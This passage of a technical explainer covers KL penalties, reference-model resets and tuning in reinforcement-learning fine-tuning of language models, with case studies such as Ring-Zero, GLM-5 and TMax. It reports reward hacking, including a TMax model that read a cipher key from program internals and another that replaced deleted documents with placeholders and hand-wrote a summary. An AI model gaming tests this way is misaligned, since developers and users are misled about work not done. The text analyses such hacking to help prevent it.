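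Iterated RLHF often resets the reference model as well. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. *DeepSeekMath* reports significant improvements from two rounds of iterated training, mostly in the first. But its method also updates the reward model between rounds, so the gains can't be attributed to the new reference alone.

Instead of jumping to the latest policy, the reference model can follow it gradually. *Multi-Preference Actor Critic* (2019) describes an early version, which updates the older policy's weights by

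new reference weights = η · policy weights + (1 − η) · old reference weights.

With η = 0.01, the reference closes half of any gap between it and the policy in about 69 updates. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, the reference trails it by about 100 updates. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves but no longer limits how far. The same method can also penalize distance from a fixed reference policy, which would limit both.

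Resetting or moving the reference is riskier with a learned reward, because a reward hack can become part of the reference. If the original model produces a hack once in a million responses, producing it every time adds 13.8 nats of KL. But if the reference is reset when the policy already produces the hack 1% of the time, going from there to every response adds only 4.6 nats to the penalized KL. A reset is therefore sensible only after an independent check shows that the latest policy is better than the current reference. This risk is less of a concern when the reward is an answer check, as in most of R1's training.

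### An online refiner instead of a fixed anchor

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, March 2026) keeps the reference model but uses it to correct the policy's responses. Given a prompt and the policy's response, the reference model has to copy the response if it is correct and otherwise make only the changes needed to fix it. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, the policy also trains on that version with the ordinary next-token objective. Good responses therefore face almost no constraint, however far the policy has drifted from the reference model.

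Ma and colleagues first tested this with PPO and a 3B Llama model on dialogue and programming problems. The reward for dialogue was learned, and the reward for programming was based on compiling and testing the code. With an ordinary KL penalty, both KL and reward leveled off early. With no constraint, reward rose, then dropped suddenly as KL rose sharply. With the refiner, reward and KL both kept rising.

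In a second test, they trained a 1.5B coding model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. DAPO alone raised the model's average score on four coding benchmarks from 25.2% to 29.3%, and adding the refiner raised it to 33.0%. The refiner also made training 48% longer, 26.3 hours instead of 17.8.

These results make the idea worth testing further, but the setup of the first comparison favors the refiner. Ma and colleagues deliberately raised the learning rate until PPO with a default KL penalty began to collapse, tuned β to make it stable again, and then applied the same settings to the refiner. This tests the KL penalty under conditions where they expected it to do badly. On dialogue, they measured success with the same kind of learned reward that the policy was optimizing, so the higher scores could partly reflect overoptimization. In the coding tests, the refiner also receives each response's reward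 and supplies corrected programs to learn from, so some of the gain may come from better training data rather than a looser constraint.

The refiner still has a coefficient to tune, the weight on the corrections. A larger weight made the reward rise faster at first, but it reduced the variety of responses and the final reward.

### A tuning procedure

The following procedure combines steps that several of these teams used.

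1. **Fix the reward scale.** Score a few thousand responses from the reference model, several per prompt, and divide the reward by its typical standard deviation within a prompt. Keep this divisor for the whole project. A verifiable reward can stay at 0 and 1.
2. **Choose a learning rate, then sweep β on a small run.** With a learned reward, the values might be 0, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, each with two random seeds. If a run is unstable, try a lower learning rate before rejecting its β.
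3. **Plot held-out quality against KL.** Save checkpoints regularly and score their responses to new prompts with people, or with a judge that played no part in training. Measure KL from the original model.
4. **Choose a checkpoint.** Pick one near the top of the curve, on the low-KL side. Read its responses and test the abilities that matter most.
5. **Confirm at full size.** Start the large run with the chosen β and compare its KL with the small run's after the same number of steps. Adjust β if they differ a lot.

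Step 3 might give the following results for a sweep with one seed per value. The numbers are made up and follow the reinforcement learning curve from the section on overoptimization, which peaks at 20 nats.

| β | Final KL (nats) | Final held-out score | Best held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1.40 | 1.79, at 20 nats |
| 0.03 | 30 | 1.75 | 1.79, at 20 nats |
| 0.1 | 12 | 1.74 | 1.74, at 12 nats |
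| 0.3 | 4 | 1.45 | 1.45, at 4 nats |

A β of 0.1 is the safest choice if its KL has leveled off, because the run ends within 3% of the best score without having to be stopped at the right moment. A team that can evaluate checkpoints frequently could do slightly better with β = 0.03, or with no penalty, by keeping the checkpoint at 20 nats. If the runs with a penalty scored higher at the same KL, instead of sharing one curve with the run without a penalty, the penalty would be doing more than stopping the run early.

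When the best of many checkpoints is chosen by win rate, its measured win rate overstates its quality. A win rate based on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so among 20 equally good checkpoints, the highest-scoring one would appear about 3 points better than it is. The final comparison therefore needs prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

*Llama 2* describes similar checks. Meta compared model versions using its latest reward models, watched for disagreement with a more general reward model trained on open datasets, and used human evaluation for major versions.

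### Does β carry over to a larger model?

Published recipes differ on whether the KL coefficient β should vary with policy size. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02 for every policy from 1.3B to 175B parameters, all with the same 6B reward model. *Llama 2* halves β for the two larger models but gives no reason. Neither choice shows which β would have been best at each size.

The KL distance in nats may transfer across policy sizes better than β does. When Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13M to 52B parameters, against the same reward model, the curves of reward against √KL were roughly parallel. They suggested that a team could use a small model's curve and a large model's starting score to predict how the large model would improve. Gao and colleagues similarly found that policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters reached their best gold reward at nearly the same KL.

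However, KL settings tuned on a small run may not suit a large one. Bai and colleagues found that smaller models were generally harder to stabilize, probably because their text differed from the 52B-model responses used to train the reward models. A small policy could therefore need a larger β or a lower learning rate for reasons that don't apply at full size. If the large run also uses a larger reward model, its policy can probably drift further, and the KL from the small run will be too low.

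### Reading the reward and KL curves

During the full-size run, the reward and KL curves are usually the first signs of whether β is suitable. Four shapes are common:

| Reward | KL | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps rising | rises, then levels off or wanders | normal training, or overoptimization | score held-out responses |
| levels off early | levels off early | β is too large, or the reward has nothing left to teach | continue from a checkpoint with a smaller β |
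| stays flat | keeps rising | drift unrelated to the reward | lower the learning rate; check the KL gradient |
| drops suddenly | shoots up | collapse or a bug | go back to a checkpoint; compare the two engines' probabilities |

Lambert shows a healthy example of the first shape, from a 7B model trained with GRPO and a verifiable reward for about a million rollouts. The reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated. β was 0, so a KL curve can level off without any penalty. With a learned reward, the policy may be overoptimizing even when the curves have this shape.

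The second shape matches the runs with an ordinary KL penalty in the refiner experiments. Looking at the rewards within each group helps find the cause. If nearly all the attempts at each problem succeed or nearly all fail, a smaller β won't help, and the run needs different problems.

Plotting the reward and the penalty separately also helps. If the code logs only the reward after subtracting the penalty, a growing penalty looks like a policy that is getting worse. With a controller, β needs its own curve, since a steadily rising β means the KL keeps exceeding its target. With reference resets, the KL from the current reference drops to zero at every reset and climbs again, so only the KL from the original model shows the overall trend.

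## Do current systems still need a reference-model penalty?

The 7B run used earlier as an example of healthy training had no KL penalty (β = 0), which is now common. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models on verifiable rewards have no KL term. Others keep one, including a trillion-parameter run from July 2026. Both groups rely mostly on verifiable rewards, so the kind of reward can't fully explain the choice. A good model trained without the penalty doesn't show that the penalty would have hurt. More useful evidence comes from the few teams that trained both with and without it.

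### The case for dropping it

A verifiable reward weakens the original reason for the penalty, since an answer check stays reliable as the policy drifts. DAPO, the GRPO variant, dropped the KL term in 2025. Its developers argued that a policy moves far from its starting model anyway when it learns long chains of reasoning. Mistral dropped the term the same year when training its Magistral reasoning model, because the policy drifted far even with a penalty and the reference model didn't seem worth its compute.

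*GLM-5* reports that the team took its reasoning objective from IcePop and removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". The objective for asynchronous agent training has no KL term either. The team reports no matching run with the penalty, so faster learning is its reason for removing the term, not a measured result. Earlier experiments only partly support the idea that a penalty slows learning. Shah and colleagues got their best results on a code-reasoning task without a penalty, but Chen and colleagues found similar gains with and without one in most of their comparisons.

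Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, tried a KL penalty when training models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, such as debugging a program or processing data. They used automated tests as the reward. A small penalty made the collapse in training less severe but also lowered the reward. They don't give the value of β or any figures for this comparison. Their final recipe sets β to 0 and relies on other ways to keep training stable.

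At first, their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Computing the model's output layer in 32-bit precision helped, which reduced the mismatch between the training and inference engines, and so did sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8. They also improved the reliability of the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which the model runs its commands. With this change alone, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000, probably because a sandbox failure can give a good attempt a reward of 0, which adds noise to the updates. They computed the updates with DPPO, which had been more stable than GRPO in pilot runs.

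The resulting 9B model improved from 49.4% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks, and from 20.5% to 29.6% on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also improved on tasks it hadn't trained on, such as AIME math problems, where its score with access to a terminal rose from 72.2% to 93.3%. Training without a penalty therefore didn't damage its math, although the model could have gotten worse at things these few benchmarks don't test.

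In effect, the team also stopped early. According to the model's download page, Ai2's *tmax 9b*, they released the checkpoint from step 200 of the 500 listed training steps because it did best on Terminal-Bench Lite. The early-stopping result of Gao and colleagues suggested this alternative to a penalty.

The same project weakens the argument that verifiable rewards are hard to exploit. Ivison and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review their original 14,601 tasks. It flagged 76.4% for tests too weak to check the whole job and another 10.9% for leaking the answer. It found only 7.7% free of problems. The team repaired most of the tasks and dropped the other flawed ones, and training on the improved set raised the Terminal-Bench Lite score from 59.8% to 65.6%. A KL penalty would have been a poor substitute for these repairs, because a policy can leave half a job undone while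 writing ordinary commands.

A light check of the 9B model's test runs still found two clear cases of cheating after the repairs. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but read the key from the program's internal data instead. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the summary by hand. Both attempts scored 0.

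### A trillion-parameter run that kept the penalty

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for keeping the penalty. The team trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active per token. They skipped supervised fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. A response to a math problem received one point for a correct answer and one for the right format.

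The first stage used the k3 KL estimator in the loss with β = 0.0001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The reset interval is the same as in R1-Zero, but β is a tenth of the value in *DeepSeek-R1*. The response length limit started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000. After 3,600 steps, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024.

This penalty is extremely weak. With k3 in the loss, its push on a sampled token is β · (1 − r), where r is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. If the policy has doubled a token's probability, the push is 0.00005, compared with about 1 from a response with an advantage of 1. The two are equal only when the reference model gives the token about 10,000 times the probability that the policy does. Surprisingly, such a small term still affects training, possibly because rewards push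 many tokens up about as often as down, while the penalty consistently pulls toward the reference and so adds up over hundreds of steps.

Keeping the reference model in GPU memory all the time is a small burden at this scale. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes 2 terabytes, less than 5% of the roughly 45 terabytes on the team's 320 H200 GPUs.

Tang and colleagues needed the penalty more for stability than to prevent reward hacking. A pretrained model rarely reasons step by step, so they chose CISPO, an update that strongly reinforces rare tokens. CISPO caps a token's importance ratio but never removes the token from the update. If a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 8, PPO's clip stops reinforcing it and clip-or-pop drops it, but Ring-Zero's CISPO update still trains on it with a weight of 5. In tests on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters, CISPO learned fastest,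 followed by DAPO and then GRPO, but GRPO was the most stable, followed by DAPO and then CISPO.

The team also tested the penalty on the 104B model. Without it, the gap between the two engines' log-probabilities kept growing. The policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens, collapsed, and then the reward crashed. With the penalty, the gap stayed small and the reward rose steadily.

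A separate experiment on the same model compared three ways of handling the mismatch between the engines:

| Importance ratio | Result |
|---|---|
| both probabilities from the inference engine | collapse within about 800 steps |
| the same, with IcePop added | failure near step 2,700 |
| training engine's probability divided by inference engine's | stable throughout |

The first version can't correct for the mismatch because its ratio doesn't include the training engine's probabilities. The third is the ordinary importance ratio π/μ, which the full Ring-Zero recipe uses.

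These two experiments don't settle whether the penalty is still needed once the ratio is corrected, because Tang and colleagues don't say whether the run without a penalty used the corrected ratio. If it did, the model needed the penalty as well as the correction. If it didn't, the run may have collapsed for the same reason as the uncorrected runs in the table, and the better ratio might have made the penalty unnecessary. Tang and colleagues conclude that the combination of the two is critical. Testing that would take four runs, one with both, one with each alone, and one with neither.

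The same team dropped the penalty in the second stage. Before resuming reinforcement learning, it collected the shortest correct responses from the first-stage model, had the model cut redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the result. This made responses shorter and reduced the mismatch between the engines. Reinforcement learning then continued with the same update and ratio correction but no KL term, because the team thought a penalty would needlessly restrict exploration from such a good starting point. The AIME 2026 score rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after the fine-tuning and 92.5% after the second stage.

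The second stage shows that this kind of update can train stably without a penalty, at least from a better starting point. The team reports no second-stage run that kept the penalty, so we can't tell whether dropping it raised the score. The loss also changed, from a sum over tokens, which favors long responses, to an average over the tokens in each response. That change alone could have made training more stable, because numerical differences between the engines build up in long responses.

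The first stage also gives some reason to doubt that a weak penalty prevents exploration. Early in training, the model became more likely to solve a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so it was finding solutions that the pretrained model almost never produced. This measure then leveled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept improving.

### Why reset the reference instead of removing it?

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason to keep a penalty but change its reference model. They measure a policy's coverage, which is the average number of samples needed to see a best response to a prompt once. A policy that gives a best response 20% of the time has a coverage of 5. Training can make the best response rarer even while the average reward rises, which they call coverage collapse.

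Suppose a prompt has a best response with reward 1, a decent one with reward 0.9 and a bad one with reward 0. The policy gives them probabilities of 17%, 73% and 10%. If each response has its own logit, one exact gradient step with a learning rate of 1 changes the probabilities to 16.9%, 74.2% and 8.9%. The average reward rises from 0.827 to 0.837, but the best response becomes less likely, because the policy produces the decent one far more often and so reinforces it more.

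In this example, the best response's probability recovers as the bad response disappears. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which this recovery takes a very long time. The starting model needs at most 6 samples on average to give the best response, but training makes that response exponentially unlikely, and the learning signal for it almost vanishes. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the best possible reward then grows exponentially in 1/√ε. The gradients are exact, so sampling noise isn't the cause.

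A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't solve this. If β is large, the policy can't get close to the best reward. If β is small enough to allow that, the penalty doesn't noticeably pull the policy back until the best response has already become extremely rare. Resetting the reference avoids this dilemma because a strong penalty in each stage can keep the best response from disappearing, while the policy can still move far from the starting model over many stages. For simplified models that learn only on top of fixed pretrained features, Huang and colleagues prove that such methods reach a near-optimal policy in a number of samples and steps that depends on the starting model's coverage.

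This result describes a worst case that nobody has shown to occur in large language models. It also applies only loosely to Ring-Zero, because under the theory the penalty should be strong within each stage, and Ring-Zero's was extremely weak. The result does show that there are alternatives to removing the penalty or keeping the reference fixed, and that both of these can fail in the same way.

Huang and colleagues show that the method Moonshot used for its 2025 Kimi models implicitly combines a KL penalty with reference resets. Its squared-error loss fits the log-ratio between the new policy and a recent one to the reward. If a response scores 0.75 above the baseline and the regularization weight is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the response's log-probability has risen by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, which makes the response about 4.5 times as likely. Raising the log-probability further increases the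 loss. As with explicit resets, this doesn't limit the total drift from the original model.

### What separates the runs with and without a penalty?

The table compares the stages for which the published details are clearest.

| Run | Starting model | Staleness | Limit on a token's update | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-Zero, first stage | pretrained only | several updates per batch | weight capped at 5 | β = 0.0001 |
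| Ring-Zero, second stage | fine-tuned on its own best responses | several updates per batch | weight capped at 5 | none |
| GLM-5, reasoning | supervised fine-tuned | none | IcePop and PPO's clip | none |
| GLM-5, agents | already trained on reasoning | several weight versions | token removed if its ratio is too far from 1 | none |
| TMax, 9B | already post-trained | up to 4 steps | DPPO | none |

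All five relied on checks of whether the model had succeeded, so reward type doesn't distinguish them. Some of these checks used a language model. The Ring-Zero team, for instance, switched to a judge that compared each response with a known answer once the problems became too hard for simple matching rules.

Staleness also doesn't explain which systems use a penalty. GLM-5 used no penalty in its reasoning stage, which trained only on fresh rollouts, or in its agent stage, which used stale ones. But staleness probably matters when nothing else controls it, since runs without a penalty were unstable in the asynchronous experiments of Shah and colleagues. GLM-5's agent stage and TMax both removed tokens whose probabilities had changed too much, which may have served the same purpose as a penalty.

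This suggests that the limit on updates matters. Ring-Zero used a penalty only in its first stage, which never removed a token. But the second stage never removed tokens either and trained stably without a penalty, so the update rule can't be the full explanation.

The starting model is the explanation that best fits the table, since the only run that began from a purely pretrained model is the one that kept the penalty. Such a model has to change the most, and Ring-Zero's responses also grew much longer during training. However, DAPO's main experiments also started from a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model and used no penalty. A penalty may therefore be more useful when training starts from a pretrained model, but it isn't always necessary.

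Run length could matter just as much, because a recipe that works without a penalty for a few hundred steps may fail over several thousand. The TMax runs lasted 500 steps, and the released model comes from step 200. Ring-Zero's IcePop run failed only near step 2,700, so a 500-step trial would not have revealed the problem.

The most plausible reading is that, with verifiable rewards, a KL penalty is one of several ways to keep training stable, and a run needs it more when the others are weak. Five runs that differ in so many ways can't establish this. The penalty made training more stable in all three direct comparisons (the Ring-Zero ablation, the TMax trial and the asynchronous runs of Shah and colleagues). None of them shows that adding a penalty improves a run that is already stable without one, and TMax reports a loss of reward with the penalty. DAPO, Magistral, GLM-5 and Ring-Zero's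 second stage show only that good results are possible without it.

### Learned rewards and mixed training

The original reason for the penalty still applies when the reward is learned, and a textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents the penalty as a typical part of RLHF. But the textbook describes the standard method and isn't evidence of how developers train current chat models.

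A more concrete example is GLM-5's last reinforcement learning stage, which aimed to make the model more accurate, more empathetic and better at tasks such as writing and translation. The team combined fixed rules with scalar and generative reward models, because scalar models are easier to exploit and generative ones are noisier. It also used responses written by human experts as examples of good style, since training only on model-written text tends to produce wordy, formulaic answers. *GLM-5* doesn't state whether this stage had a KL penalty, so we can't infer from the team's decision to drop it for reasoning whether they also dropped it when the reward was learned.

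Among smaller projects from 2026, *From Outcomes to Strategies* kept a penalty with a partly learned reward, while Liu, Yu and colleagues left it out of their runs with reasoning judges. A team with a learned reward has good reason to keep a penalty, but a commonly used value may be too weak. When Liu, Yu and colleagues tested a non-reasoning judge, policies hacked the reward at every β.

A developer who trains on several kinds of task can use a different β for each. DeepSeek reports that, for V3.2, different domains benefited from different penalty strengths, and that in some, such as math, a weak penalty or none at all could work better. This is simple to implement because each rollout's loss can have its own β, but it saves less than removing the penalty everywhere. If math has no penalty, the reference model doesn't have to be run on the math rollouts, but it still has to be available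 for the others.

Dropping the penalty also removes the only term in the objective that refers to the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier abilities. As described earlier, training on the policy's own responses usually causes little forgetting, even without a penalty. The risk is greater when a model goes through several stages with different goals, because each stage can damage abilities learned in an earlier one.

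The GLM-5 team dealt with this at the end of training. In a final stage, the policy responds to prompts from the earlier stages, and the checkpoints from the ends of those stages act as teachers. Each token's advantage is

log(teacher's probability / policy's probability).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.1, the advantage is log 4, or about 1.39, so the update makes the token more likely. This advantage is the k1 estimator with its sign reversed and the teacher in place of the reference model. The team removed the KL penalty from its reasoning objective but later used the same kind of term as the whole objective, to recover skills that had weakened. Unlike an ordinary penalty, this later step doesn't constrain the policy while it is learning, and it can use a different teacher for each skill. But it directly restores only the skills for which the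 team has a good checkpoint and suitable prompts.
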